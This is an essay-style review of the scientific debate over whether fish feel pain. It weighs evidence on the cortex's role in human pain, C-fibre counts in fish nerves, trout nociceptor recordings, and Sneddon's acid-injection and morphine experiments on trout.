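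Key uses Penfield's results as evidence that stimulating the cortex can cause pain. He explains the low rate of pain by noting that patients also reported complex images, such as faces, at only 5 per cent of the sites Penfield stimulated in visual areas. Devor finds the comparison misleading, because stimulating those same areas produced simple lights and patterns almost everywhere. Nobody sees a face when a doctor stimulates the retina, so faces evidently need elaborate processing, but crude stimulation of the spinal cord, brainstem or thalamus reliably causes pain.

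Epileptic seizures also stimulate the cortex, but they seldom begin with pain, even when they start in the insula. Some researchers suggest that pain needs several areas of cortex to be active at once. Devor replies that seizures often spread across the cortex but are still rarely painful.

Other scientists emphasise the few sites where stimulation does produce pain. The review *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* cites them as evidence for the insula's role, along with findings that the insula is among the first regions to respond to a noxious stimulus and that its activity tracks how much pain people report. Devor suspects that the current's effects at these sites spread to regions below the cortex. He also quotes a neurosurgeon who has operated on more than 175 tumours of the insula and has never seen a patient feel pain when he stimulated or cut into the back of it. This is one surgeon's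 recollection, and he says he did not map every case.

Devor's suspicion also weakens his own best comparison. The thalamus sends signals to the cortex, so pain that begins with a current in the thalamus might still be felt in the cortex. The stimulation results are evidence against the idea that activity in one patch of cortex is enough for pain, but they are much weaker evidence about whether pain can occur without a cortex.

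### Damage to the somatosensory cortex

Surgeons once tried to cure chronic pain by removing the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that represents the painful limb. Devor writes that patients got temporary relief at best, and that surgeons no longer offer the operation even for severe pain that nothing else relieves. Strokes often damage parts of the pain matrix, but they almost never leave people unable to feel pain, and many cause lasting pain. By contrast, damage to the primary visual cortex reliably leaves people blind in part or all of the visual field.

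Pain can survive serious damage to the cortex. After a stroke in the right parietal lobe, some people insist that their left arm belongs to somebody else, but they still wince, pull the arm away and report pain when a doctor applies a noxious stimulus to it.

Key cites patients who stopped feeling pain in a limb after a stroke or an injury. Michel, in *Fish and Microchips*, also cites lesion studies as confirming that people need specific parts of the primary somatosensory cortex to feel pain. Devor answers that such losses of pain are highly unusual and almost always temporary, but he gives no figures. Bushnell, Duncan and colleagues (1999), in *Pain perception*, had already described the role of the primary somatosensory cortex as controversial, partly because brain scans did not consistently show it responding to pain.

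Even a permanent loss would tell us little about suffering. Shriver points out that some pathways run from the spinal cord to the brain regions involved in the unpleasantness of pain without going through the primary somatosensory cortex, so a patient could lose that cortex and still suffer.

### A man without an insula or anterior cingulate

For a long time, the evidence on the insula and the anterior cingulate was weak. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues described six stroke patients who had pain asymbolia after damage to the insula. All six had damage on one side only, often extending into neighbouring areas, and the doctors tested them soon after their strokes. Nobody has replicated the finding. Surgeons in the 1950s and 1960s reported that cutting the cingulate made chronic pain less distressing, but mostly without proper control groups. Only two teams later measured such a patient's responses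 to painful heat or cold, and both found that ratings of intensity and unpleasantness had gone up.

*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes tests on a 55-year-old man it calls Roger. A viral infection at 28 destroyed much of his brain, including 90 per cent of the insula, 99 per cent of the anterior cingulate and all of the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions. He has severe amnesia and cannot smell or taste, but his intelligence, speech and attention are normal.

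On four days, Roger held one hand in water at 33 °C and then put it in circulating water at 0 °C. The researchers told him to keep it in for as long as he could. A curtain hid the hand, and nobody told him which tank came next. He moved a slider to rate his pain, on some days for intensity and on others for unpleasantness, and the researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because of his amnesia.

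Roger left his hand in the warm water for the full three minutes every time. He pulled it out of the cold water after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He gave the maximum pain rating in three of the cold trials and 8.7 out of 10 in the fourth. A specialist who watched silent video without knowing the water temperature saw signs of pain on Roger's face about 36 per cent of the time in the cold trials and never in the warm ones. His heart rate rose in the cold water, and he shouted far more than healthy volunteers usually do.

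Feinstein and colleagues conclude that people can suffer from pain without the insula, anterior cingulate or amygdala. Because Roger's pain seemed excessive, they suggest that these regions help to control pain, so losing them can make it worse. They are more tentative about this second idea. Their caution is justified because the comparison group averaged 29 years of age, much younger than Roger, and one man's low tolerance for cold could have many causes.

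Roger's primary somatosensory cortex on both sides, his left secondary somatosensory cortex, and a strip of cortex next to the missing cingulate all survive, which matters for interpreting his case. The researchers tried to scan his brain during pain to see which regions were active, but he could not keep still. His brain had also had more than 25 years to reorganise. Feinstein and colleagues argue that if other tissue could take over the work of the damaged regions, then pain never strictly required them.

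Key objected to this case and to a similar one that Antonio Damasio and colleagues reported in 2013. He thinks that some working insula might have survived in both patients, that insula damage interfered with pain in Berthier's patients, and that neither team used scans to show that the insula was inactive. Shriver replies that Key holds these two studies to a much higher standard than Berthier's, whose patients had far less damage. He adds that in 2009 Starr and colleagues scanned two patients who had damage to one insula. Both could still describe how strong and how unpleasant a noxious stimulus was, and the researchers detected no activity in the insula on either side.

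Key's remaining objection, which is the strongest, is that even if Roger needs no insula to feel pain, he may need some cortex. Key describes pain as produced by a network that can keep functioning after it loses one or more of its nodes. Roger's case doesn't contradict this. Neither does a broader survey of brain injuries by Phil Halper and colleagues, described in the University of Texas at Arlington's *Do fish feel pain?* (2021). They conclude that no single region of cortex seems necessary for the unpleasantness of pain, but this does not show that a person could lose every region and still find pain unpleasant. One of Halper's colleagues, David Rudrauf, was also on the team that tested Roger, so the two papers are not fully independent.

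### Necessary now, or necessary always

Shriver distinguishes two senses in which a brain region can be necessary for pain. In the weaker sense, switching the region off at a particular moment would stop the pain at that moment. In the stronger sense, nobody could ever feel pain without the region, however long the brain had to adapt. Shriver thinks parts of the human cortex are necessary only in the weaker sense. In the patients Starr tested, the somatosensory cortex and part of the prefrontal cortex responded more strongly than usual, perhaps because they had taken over some of the insula's functions.

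The "sense that matters" in Shriver's title is the stronger one. He means that it matters to the question about fish, which never had these regions to lose, and he isn't making a moral point. If Shriver is right, the weaker sense describes only which parts a human brain happens to use.

Shriver then considers Key's network. The areas that seem to have compensated in Starr's patients were also cortical, so perhaps only cortex can do what the damaged areas did. Shriver proposes to settle this by asking what the cortical pain regions allow a mammal to do that a fish cannot. He argues that one of the best measures of pain in laboratory mammals is whether an animal learns to avoid a place where it was hurt. Mammals with damage to the anterior cingulate or insula still show some reactions to a noxious stimulus, but they stop avoiding the place. He writes that people with similar damage or on certain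 doses of morphine say they feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant. Fish, birds and reptiles can all learn to avoid such places. Shriver cautiously concludes that other parts of the brain do for them what the cingulate and insula do for mammals.

Shriver's argument leaves two explanations open if fish can learn to avoid a place without the brain regions mammals use to do so. Fish may feel pain by other means, or this kind of learning may not require pain, and mammals may use cortex for it because they use cortex for so much else. Shriver tries to address this with a study by Clark and Squire (1998), who found that people learning to link a signal with an event need to be aware of the link if there is a pause between the two, but not if the signal lasts until the event. He adds that the anterior cingulate is involved in learning with a pause when the event is noxious. He does not show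 that fish learn to avoid places this way, though, and Key thinks they do it by reflex. Experiments on goldfish with their forebrains removed bear on this disagreement.

### Children born without most of their cortex

Because Roger and the stroke patients all kept a good deal of cortex, some scientists look to children with hydranencephaly. These children are born with little or no cerebral cortex, and fluid fills much of the space where it should be. Most die in the womb or within a few weeks of birth, and others remain in a vegetative state. A few survive and react to sounds, fix their gaze on objects and follow them with their eyes.

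The neuroscientist Björn Merker made these children an important part of his case in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). He spent a week with five families and reported that the children smiled and laughed, fussed and cried, and responded differently to familiar people. According to Klein and Barron (2016), who rely on Merker in arguing that insects have experiences, the rest of his evidence comes from anaesthesia, vegetative states, brain damage and experimental lesions. Merker concludes that the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, is enough for subjective experience in humans. He thinks its connected structures bring together what is happening around an animal, what its body needs and what it should do next. All vertebrates have a midbrain, so if he is right, a fish is not missing anything that experience requires.

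Michel raises two objections. The first is that the amount of surviving cortex varies widely from child to child, and nobody has measured it precisely in the children who respond, so those children may be the ones with the most cortex left. Better scans could in principle resolve this objection.

A second possibility is that the children respond without feeling anything. Monkeys can still move their eyes to a target after researchers remove their visual cortex. So can people with blindsight, who have lost the primary visual cortex and say they do not see the target. Michel adds that circuits below the cortex could also produce emotional reactions unconsciously. On this view, the children's missing cortex is a defeater, a reason not to infer pain from pain-like behaviour, and the same might be true for fish.

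Scans cannot settle the second objection. Doctors know that people with blindsight do not consciously see the target only because the patients tell them, and a child with hydranencephaly cannot speak. Blindsight is also a narrow ability, usually found in someone who is otherwise awake and aware, which is very different from a child laughing with her parents and crying when upset, all without experience. But Michel's point requires only that this be possible. He concludes that it may be as hard to tell whether these children feel pain as it is with animals, and he leaves the cases out of the rest of his argument.

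Setting these cases aside seems fair if the aim is to prove something to a committed sceptic. But a sceptic who is certain that fish feel nothing because they have no cortex should be equally certain that a child who really has none feels nothing, and few people would operate on such a child without an anaesthetic on the strength of that argument. Critics can dispute Merker's wider case without being certain that such a child feels nothing. *Is cortex necessary?* (Allen-Hermanson, 2016) argues that Klein and Barron overestimate the strength of their evidence that consciousness does not depend on the cortex.

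### Rats whose forebrain was disconnected

In experiments that Key describes, Matthies and Franklin injected diluted formalin, an irritant, into rats' paws. A rat normally responds by shaking and licking the paw and keeping its weight off it. Decerebrate rats, in which a surgical cut had separated the forebrain from the brainstem, still reacted to the formalin.

Key rejects the idea that rats feel pain in the brainstem, because morphine did not reduce the reactions of the decerebrate rats. It did reduce the reactions of rats that had undergone a sham operation, which left the connections intact. Morphine injected directly into the cortex also weakens rats' reactions. Key infers that morphine acts in the forebrain, where it changes how the injury feels, and that the decerebrate rats were reacting without feeling anything.

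The experiment shows that morphine needs a connected forebrain to reduce these reactions, but not that the rat feels pain in the forebrain. Devor distinguishes producing pain from adjusting it, and the forebrain might only adjust it. Morphine might act on the forebrain, which then sends signals down to quieten circuits in the brainstem. A cut would stop those signals whether the pain arose above or below it. Key notes elsewhere that painkillers can also act directly in the spinal cord and brainstem, which makes it puzzling that the drug did nothing in the decerebrate rats.

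Key's reading also casts doubt on the measure he relies on. If a rat can lick and shake without feeling anything, then a drug that reduces licking and shaking in a normal rat may not be reducing a feeling. He could answer that feeling adds to the reflex in a normal rat and that morphine removes the addition. That is possible, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from morphine only suppressing the reflex.

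Learning is better evidence for Key's view. Normal rats easily learn to avoid electric shocks, but decerebrate rats do not. Normal rats also escape from a cold surface at about 16 °C, well before it is dangerous, whereas their brainstem reflexes begin only below 5 °C. Key takes these findings to mean that the upper brain recognises a threat early and that rats feel pain. The findings do suggest that a rat needs its forebrain for more than reflexes, but decerebration disconnects the thalamus, hippocampus and amygdala as well as the cortex, so the results don't show which of these losses explains the difference.

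### Theories that put pain below the cortex

Devor thinks pain may be an exception among the senses. An animal needs a great deal of processing to tell from the pattern of light on its retina whether it is looking at a passing cloud or a charging rhinoceros. A noxious stimulus needs much less, because the message that matters, to get away, is already available where the first nerve fibre connects with the next cell. Pain could therefore have been the earliest kind of conscious experience, and the cortex a later addition that helps an animal work out what the pain means.

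Baron and Devor (2022), in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, develop this into a theory of what the cortex is for. They conjecture that a source of consciousness already existed below the cortex before the cortex grew, and that the cortex grew because it could supply that source with information that takes heavy computation to extract. Baron, Minert and Devor (2025), in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, add that "raw consciousness emerged with pain".

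Part of the support for the theory comes from anaesthesia. Devor and his colleagues found that tiny injections of an anaesthetic into one small area of a rat's brainstem make the animal lose consciousness and stop responding to noxious stimuli. Damage to small areas below the cortex can also put people into a coma, whereas damage to the visual cortex causes blindness without dulling consciousness in general. But a region can be necessary for consciousness without being where consciousness arises. The brainstem region might, for example, keep the cortex awake. Support for the theory also comes largely from one group, since Devor is an author of all three of these papers. Damasio and Damasio (2016), in *Pain and other feelings in animals*, make the more modest claim that human feelings do not depend exclusively on the cortex. They think this makes it unwarranted to rule out feeling in animals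 whose cortex differs from ours.

Baron and colleagues' use of the word "raw" is close to Derbyshire's distinction between raw pain and knowing that one is in pain. Most of the human evidence concerns pain that people know they have, because the patients rated or described it. Roger and the stroke patients therefore show how much cortex a person can lose and still know that he is in pain. The children with hydranencephaly and the decerebrate rats could at most have raw pain, which they have no way to report.

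Derbyshire puts "pain" in quotation marks when he writes about the raw kind, which suggests that he doubts it should be called pain. The IASP definition is less strict because it does not require the creature to know that it is having the experience.

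## The shortage of C fibres in fish nerves

Rose has another argument against fish pain, based on the nerves that start in the skin. Even if some part of a fish's brain could produce pain, the nerves leading to it might carry very little of the signal that makes people suffer.

A-delta fibres have an insulating fatty sheath called myelin, which C fibres lack. Myelin and thickness both make a fibre conduct faster. A-delta fibres are about 2 to 6 micrometres across, according to the veterinary review *Neuroanatomy of spinal nociception and pain in dogs and cats*. *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* gives conduction speeds of about 15 metres per second for A-delta fibres and about 1 for C fibres. If you drop a hot pan on your foot, roughly a metre of nerve from your spinal cord, the A-delta signal gets there in less than a tenth of a second and the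 C signal about a second later. Researchers call the early prick first pain and the later burn second pain.

*Can fish really feel pain?* (Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the role of C fibres with the example of hitting a thumb with a hammer. The first pain is brief, easy to locate and "not particularly unpleasant". The second, which comes from C fibres, is slower, more diffuse and much worse. C fibres also cause the suffering in burns, toothache and crushing injuries. A nerve block that silences them removes the second pain, while repeated C-fibre signals strengthen it through their effects in the spinal cord.

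### Counting the fibres

In *Anatomical and Electrophysiological Analysis of the Trigeminal Nerve in a Teleost Fish*, Sneddon (2002) studied the nerve that serves the face. She cut sections of its three branches from three rainbow trout and measured the fibres under a light microscope. About 4 per cent were C fibres, 33 per cent were A-delta fibres, and the rest were thicker. She notes that an earlier study found 50 per cent C fibres in the same nerve of cats and humans.

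That earlier study used an electron microscope. Sneddon decided she didn't need one because she saw so few C fibres. But a light microscope cannot separate details much smaller than 0.2 micrometres, and her thinnest C fibres measured 0.1, so she may have missed some. She probably didn't miss most of them, because she also recorded from the nerve cells of six other trout and found very few of the long electrical pulses she expected from C fibres.

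Roques and colleagues (2010) counted fibres in the tail nerves of carp. According to Rose and colleagues, 38.7 per cent were A-delta or C fibres, and C fibres alone made up about 5 per cent. The sample seems to have been very small. *Differential responses of Nile tilapia (Oreochromis niloticus) to fin clip wounding* (Abbink, Roques and colleagues, 2009) gives the same combined figure from electron microscopy of five nerve sections, apparently all from one carp, with a range of 27 to 48 per cent. Rose and colleagues compare the carp with the sural nerve, which serves the skin of the calf and foot in humans. C fibres make up 83 per cent of that nerve's fibres in humans and 82 per cent in rats.

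Sharks and rays, which have cartilage skeletons and are not teleosts, have even fewer C fibres. In *Quantitative study of primary sensory neurone populations of three species* (1993), Snow, Plenderleith and Wright used an electron microscope to count fibres in the dorsal roots, where sensory fibres enter the spinal cord. Fewer than 1 per cent had no myelin in a long-tailed stingray and a large shovelnose ray. In smaller shovelnose rays and small black-tip sharks, 14 to 38 per cent had none, but each of these fibres had its own supporting cell, unlike C fibres in mammals. Snow and colleagues concluded that the small animals were still growing their myelin.

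| Animal | Nerve | C fibres, as a share of all fibres | Mammals for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow trout | Trigeminal (face) | About 4% | About 50% in cats and humans |
| Common carp | Tail | About 5% | 82% in rats and 83% in humans (sural nerve) |
| Long-tailed stingray, large shovelnose ray | Dorsal roots | Under 1% | A majority of the sensory cells that supply these roots |
| Small shovelnose rays and black-tip sharks | Dorsal roots | 14 to 38% without myelin, probably immature | As above |

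The human share of C fibres is 50 per cent in the face and 83 per cent in the leg. The trout's 4 per cent should be compared with the figure for the face, not the leg figure that Rose and colleagues use. Even so, the human share is about 12 times larger.

### From few C fibres to no suffering

Rose and colleagues' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most nociceptors in mammals are C fibres, and these cause the pain that people suffer from. A-delta fibres give a quick warning.
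2. People born with far fewer C fibres than normal do not feel pain normally, although they still have a much larger share than any teleost studied.
3. Teleosts have very few C fibres, and sharks and rays have almost none.
4. So nociception in fish serves to trigger escape and avoidance, and slow, agonising pain is not part of what it does.

The conclusion in step 4 is only about second pain. Rose and colleagues also conclude that fish are unlikely to feel pain of any kind, but that conclusion depends on their other arguments, about the cortex and behaviour. Someone could accept every step here and still believe that a hook hurts a trout in the way a needle hurts a person.

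Step 3 is well supported for the few species examined, but the counts don't show how many of the fibres are nociceptors. Some C fibres in mammals respond to warmth or gentle touch, as *Specific Paucity of Unmyelinated C-Fibers in Cutaneous Peripheral Nerves* points out, and Rose and colleagues themselves write that only electrical recordings can identify the nociceptors.

### People born unable to feel pain

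Step 2 relies on a rare inherited condition, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (an inability to sweat). Children with it do not react to noxious stimuli. They injure themselves, break bones without noticing and have repeated fevers, according to *Novel and Novel De Novo Mutations in NTRK1*. The usual cause is a fault in the gene *NTRK1*, which encodes a receptor that certain sensory nerve cells need to grow and survive.

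Rose and colleagues report that C fibres make up 24 to 28 per cent of these patients' sensory fibres and that the patients' A-delta fibres are within the normal range. They reason that if 24 per cent is too few for normal pain, it is hard to see how 4 per cent could be enough for a fish to feel pain.

But other accounts of the condition report that it affects the A-delta fibres too. One of the two studies Rose and colleagues cite for their figures, by Guo and colleagues, examined two Taiwanese brothers. According to *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhydrosis*, that study found a loss of small fibres both with and without myelin, and those with myelin include the A-delta fibres. The paper also reports the same loss in a child patient. *Novel and Novel De Novo Mutations in NTRK1* describes a complete absence of the small fibres without myelin and a mild loss of those with it.

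These patients are also a poor comparison for fish, because the faulty gene probably removes both A-delta and C nociceptors, whereas a trout has plenty of working nociceptors. If A-delta fibres produce first pain, patients with a normal set of working A-delta nociceptors should feel a pinprick. But *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain With Anhidrosis*, a separate case report, describes a complete loss of pain and temperature sensation over the body. Many of the fibres that survive in these patients probably do something else. A better human comparison would be someone who had lost only the C fibres, and the nerve block, which abolishes second pain, comes closer to that.

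### Whether a small share means a weak signal

The percentage of C fibres in a nerve depends on how many other fibres the nerve contains, so it does not measure the number of C fibres. In a nerve of 10,000 fibres, 400 C fibres make up 4 per cent, but the same 400 would make up 40 per cent if the nerve had only 600 other fibres. How strongly the brain responds also depends on how fast the fibres fire and what the spinal cord does with their signals.

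Frogs are evidence against treating the share of C fibres in a nerve as a measure of suffering. Sneddon's 2002 paper reports that 65 per cent of the fibres in the frog trigeminal nerve are C fibres, a higher share than in humans, though frogs have no neocortex. Rose is unlikely to conclude that frogs suffer more than we do. Sneddon's later review, *Pain in aquatic animals*, adds that reptiles have far fewer C fibres than other land vertebrates.

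Sneddon suggests that C fibres became more common when vertebrates moved onto land, where falls, sudden temperature changes and concentrated chemicals do more damage than they do in water. Reptiles are a problem for this idea too, because they live on land and so should have many C fibres. She calls the idea only a hypothesis, and in 2002 she accepted that fish "have less neural wiring dedicated to nociception".

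The number of C fibres probably still matters to some extent. When researchers stimulate only the C fibres in a small patch of human skin with a single brief pulse of heat, volunteers generally do not feel clear pain. *"First pain" in humans* suggests that C fibres cause pain reliably only when their signals add up over a larger area and a longer time. A fish with few C fibres would have fewer signals to add up, though its spinal cord could have evolved to respond to fewer.

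The naked mole-rat, an almost hairless rodent that lives underground, has a similar shortage. Its ratio of C to A fibres is unusually low in two nerves that serve the skin of its hind legs, though not in the nerves that serve the muscles. It is also insensitive to some noxious stimuli. However, *Independent evolution of pain insensitivity in African mole-rats* reports that the C fibres in its skin almost entirely lack two signalling chemicals that many C fibres in other rodents contain. The insensitivity therefore can't be explained by the low number of C fibres alone, which makes it weaker support for Rose than it first appears.

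### What the trout's A-delta fibres can do

In mammals, many C fibres are polymodal, meaning they respond to damaging pressure, heat and chemicals. If trout A-delta fibres do this too, the shortage of C fibres may matter less. Ashley, Sneddon and McCrohan (2007) tested this in *Nociception in fish* by recording from single nerve cells that serve the heads of 39 trout. Of the 121 receptors studied, 17 were polymodal nociceptors and 22 were nociceptors that responded to pressure and heat. Another 18 responded to pressure and chemicals, and the other 64 only to touch or pressure. Conduction speeds show that most of the trout's polymodal nociceptors are A-delta fibres.

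Ashley, Sneddon and McCrohan (2006) found 7 polymodal nociceptors among 27 receptors in the trout's cornea, which had lower thresholds for pressure and heat than the skin on the rest of the head. Mettam, McCrohan and Sneddon (2012), in *Characterisation of chemosensory trigeminal receptors in the rainbow trout, Oncorhynchus mykiss*, tested receptors with irritants. All the receptors responded to carbon dioxide in fizzy water, and most responded to weak acids and very strong salt solution.

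Sneddon concludes that trout A-delta fibres "act in the same way as mammalian C fibres". That is right about the range of stimuli they respond to, but Ashley and colleagues found a difference that supports Rose's argument. Mammalian nociceptors can become more sensitive after an injury, which is partly why a burn stays sore. When Ashley and colleagues tried to produce this effect in trout with heat and chemicals, the receptors either returned to their earlier responses or were permanently damaged. So trout may lack one cause of lingering soreness. However, the experiment tested only the receptors, and in mammals the spinal cord can also amplify signals after an injury.

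The trout also had no receptors for painful cold. None of the 120 receptors tested responded to temperatures between 4 and minus 7 °C. Sneddon points out that trout can encounter very cold water in the wild, where pain from cold would be a disadvantage.

### Nociceptors in sharks and skates

Snow and colleagues inferred from their counts that sharks and rays "lack the neural apparatus essential for the sensation of pain". Rose and colleagues cite other evidence for this. Leonard (1985) recorded from Atlantic stingrays and found no fibres that responded to acid or intense heat, although some responded to strong pressure. They also cite a great hammerhead shark with 96 stingray barbs embedded in its mouth, throat and tongue. The shark evidently went on eating stingrays, but a hungry animal may put up with pain to get food.

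In *Ancient somatosensory circuit architectures employ flexible molecular strategies*, Lee, Frazel and colleagues (2026) recorded which genes were active in individual cells from embryos of the little skate, a relative of the rays. They found two broad kinds of sensory cell. One had an active gene for a channel that detects touch. The other had several genes typical of mammalian nociceptors, including *trpv1*, whose channel responds to heat, and *ntrk1*, the skate's version of the gene that is faulty in people with inherited insensitivity to pain. Lee and colleagues think these cells resemble mammalian A-delta nociceptors. They also found that cells in the top layers of the skate's spinal cord use genes that in mammals mark the layers receiving nociceptive signals. By contrast, Rose and colleagues had cited a study in which the outermost of these layers was missing in two rays and a shark.

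This weakens the claim that sharks and rays have no nociceptors, but does not refute it. Lee and colleagues studied embryos and did not record responses to injury. Their main finding was that the skate's nociceptor-like cells combine genes that in mammals belong to different kinds of cell. Two of them, *runx3* and *ntrk3*, mark mammalian nerve cells that sense the position of muscles. If genes have changed function to that extent, an active *trpv1* gene does not prove that the cell detects harm.

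If electrical recordings in several more species confirm that sharks and rays have no nociceptors, these animals probably feel no pain when something cuts or burns their skin. They could still have other feelings, and possibly other kinds of pain, like the pain that can follow a stroke. The finding would also weaken the common argument that fish must feel pain because any animal needs it to survive, since sharks and rays have survived for hundreds of millions of years. But it would be little evidence about trout, which do have nociceptors. Lampreys, whose ancestors split off before sharks and bony fish separated, also have receptors that respond to damaging stimuli. Sneddon takes this as a hint that sharks and rays may have lost something their ancestors had.

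### Sharp pain without the burn

A shortage of C fibres cannot by itself rule out pain in fish, because signals from A-delta fibres are enough to cause conscious pain in people. In humans, pain from a sharp point travels mainly in A-delta fibres and pain from blunt pressure mainly in C fibres, according to the studies that *Quick Discrimination of Adelta and C Fiber Mediated Pain* draws on.

This allows a position between Rose's and Sneddon's, that fish feel sharp pain but little or none of the burning, lingering kind. It requires fish to be conscious, and Feinberg and Mallatt (2013) argue in *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* that all vertebrates are. Their evidence is that all vertebrate brains have several levels of maps of the body and the outside world, which they think an animal experiences as mental images. In mammals, the maps that matter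 for this are in the cortex. In fish, they say, the best-documented maps, including those for noxious stimuli, are in the optic tectum. If they are right, the fibre counts suggest that fish feel something like first pain.

Key again denies that the tectum can produce sensations. A body map may also do more to locate an injury than to make it feel bad, so Feinberg and Mallatt's theory supports the claim that fish have sensations better than the claim that they suffer.

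Even if fish feel only sharp pain, it might not be brief. First pain in humans is short partly because researchers study it with short stimuli, such as a laser pulse or a pinprick. The polymodal receptors that Sneddon recorded in trout adapt slowly, so they keep firing while the stimulus lasts. A hook that stays in the jaw, or acid that stays under the skin, could keep producing A-delta signals.

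## Trout injected with acid and bee venom

The nociceptors in a trout's skin show that it can detect an injury, but it is harder to find out whether the injury matters to the trout, because a trout cannot tell us whether it is in pain. To find out, Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle injured trout in 2003 and watched how long their behaviour stayed disturbed. Rose and colleagues call this perhaps the most publicised study to claim that fish feel pain, and they think later studies repeated its mistakes.

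### Recordings from the trout's face

Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003), in *Do fishes have nociceptors?*, first recorded from nerve cells that serve the face while they pressed on the skin, heated it and applied acid. They found 58 receptors that responded to at least one of these. They counted a receptor as a nociceptor if it responded to both pressure and heat above 40 °C. Twenty-two did, and 18 of those also responded to acid, which made them polymodal.

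The trout were under anaesthetic, so the recordings could not show whether a trout feels anything when these receptors fire.

### Injections into the lips

For the behavioural part of the study, each trout lived alone in a gravel-bottomed tank with a lid that shaded one half. The researchers trained the fish to swim to a feeding ring when a light came on. They then anaesthetised all twenty and injected 0.1 ml of fluid into the lips of fifteen. Five received weak acetic acid, five bee venom and five harmless salt water. The researchers handled the other five without injecting them. After half an hour of recovery, they watched the fish, switched on the light and offered food, and repeated this until the fish ate.

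Trout that were injected with salt water or only handled took about 80 minutes on average to eat. Those injected with acid or venom took almost three hours, and they breathed much faster. They also rocked from side to side on their pectoral fins while resting on the gravel, about once every two or three minutes. The trout injected with acid sometimes rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank walls. The venom group did not, although Allen describes rubbing as an effect of the venom.

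Rose and colleagues give more weight to how little the trout changed. The injured fish swam as much as before, did not hide under the lid and ate within three hours, even though the injection, scaled up by body weight, would be more than 100 millilitres in an adult human. Rose and colleagues also point out that salt water had no more effect than handling, although such an injection would hurt a person badly, and they take this as evidence against the idea that a fishing hook hurts. The inference about hooks is weak, because the trout were unconscious when the needle went in. The salt-water result also supports Sneddon's case, because if the needle and the volume of fluid made no difference, the acid and the venom must have caused the changes in the other fish.

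Rose and colleagues suggest that the rocking was a loss of balance after the anaesthetic. But every fish had the anaesthetic, and only the fish injected with acid or venom rocked. The anaesthetic could still have contributed if it made the fish unsteady and the injury made this worse.

Rose and colleagues have a better objection to the rubbing evidence. If pain made the acid group rub their lips, the venom group should have rubbed theirs too. Sneddon answers that different kinds of pain may produce different behaviour. This may be true, since people respond differently to a burn and a cramp, but it means that nobody could have predicted which behaviour would count as a sign of pain. Rose and colleagues accuse the researchers of deciding that after seeing the results.

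They also find it contradictory that a trout would avoid food to protect a sore mouth and then scrape that mouth along the gravel. This objection is weaker, because people with a bruised elbow both rub it and avoid leaning on it, and in mammals touch signals can reduce signals from an injury.

Acid injected into the trout's lips could have leaked into their mouths and over their gills, which might explain their faster breathing even if their lips didn't hurt. Rose and colleagues propose adding a fluorescent dye to the injected fluid to see where it goes.

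### What morphine changed

Sneddon (2003), in *The Evidence for Pain in Fish*, tested whether a painkiller would remove these effects. She used five groups of five trout. Before treatment, the fish beat their gills about 52 times a minute.

| Treatment | Gill beats per minute afterwards | Time until feeding | Rocking per minute | Rubbing per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling, salt water or morphine alone | About 67 | About 80 minutes | None | None |
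| Acid | About 93 | About 170 minutes | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Acid and morphine | About 67 | About 80 minutes | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Morphine almost stopped the rocking and rubbing and brought feeding and breathing back to the level of the control fish. Drowsiness is a poor explanation for these changes, because trout that received morphine without acid breathed, swam and fed much like trout that Sneddon had only handled.

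Groups of five fish are very small, and the statistics have problems. The morphine paper and the earlier paper contain the same test statistics for feeding and breathing, which suggests that the two experiments share some fish and are not fully independent. Sneddon reports comparing five groups, but the probabilities printed for feeding, swimming and use of shelter fit a comparison of three or four. The most important comparison, between acid alone and acid with morphine, does not have this problem. Its result is clear for rubbing and on the conventional borderline of significance for rocking.

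Critics have paid more attention to the morphine dose, which was printed as the equivalent of 3,000 milligrams per kilogram of fish. Rose and colleagues put the usual dose for a small mammal at 2 milligrams per kilogram, and they calculate that the printed figure is ten times the lethal dose for any bird or mammal ever studied. Sneddon later said that it was a misprint for 300. Her account is believable, because her paper on trout and new objects, published a month after the original, also gives 300.

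Even 300 milligrams of morphine per kilogram would kill a mammal, but it did not change how the trout swam. Rose and colleagues conclude that morphine works differently in trout. It may, but Sneddon took the dose from an experiment on goldfish, in which the same amount stopped the fish from learning to avoid electric shocks and naloxone reversed the effect. Naloxone blocks opioid receptors, the sites on nerve cells where morphine acts, so morphine seems to work through the usual receptors in goldfish at least. Sneddon did not give naloxone to her trout.

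The trout may have needed a large dose for even a small effect simply because little of the morphine reached their brain and spinal cord. When other researchers injected radioactively labelled morphine into Atlantic salmon, most of it went to the head kidney and little reached the brain and spinal cord. If the same happens in trout, it is also less certain that the drug reduced their reactions by acting on the brain.

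### Trout that ignored a new object

Pain takes up attention, so people with a headache judge words more slowly and remember fewer of them. In *Novel Object Test*, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003) asked whether an injury would distract a trout from something that normally frightens it.

The researchers built towers from Lego Duplo bricks and lowered them into the tank about 10 centimetres from the trout's head. Each tower stayed for 15 minutes, and the fish saw one of a different shape and colour every hour, five in all. The researchers had injected 2 per cent acetic acid into the lips of half the trout and salt water into the lips of the rest. The acid solution was stronger than before, and its effects last five or six hours. Ten trout saw new objects, and another ten saw an object they had already lived with for about eight hours a day over four days. Ten more saw new objects after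 an injection of morphine.

| Test | Time more than 10 cm away: salt water | Time more than 10 cm away: acid | Time within 5 cm: salt water | Time within 5 cm: acid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object | 77% | 20% | 2% | 32% |
| Familiar object | 22% | 33% | 28% | 36% |
| New object, with morphine | 58% | 44% | 11% | 13% |

The uninjured trout kept away from new objects and breathed faster when one appeared. They did neither with the familiar object, so novelty alarmed them. The trout injected with acid hardly avoided the new objects. Sneddon and colleagues write that these trout spent most of their time close to the object, but the figures fit better with the trout ignoring it. They spent almost half their time between 5 and 10 centimetres away, roughly where they had been when the object was lowered into the tank.

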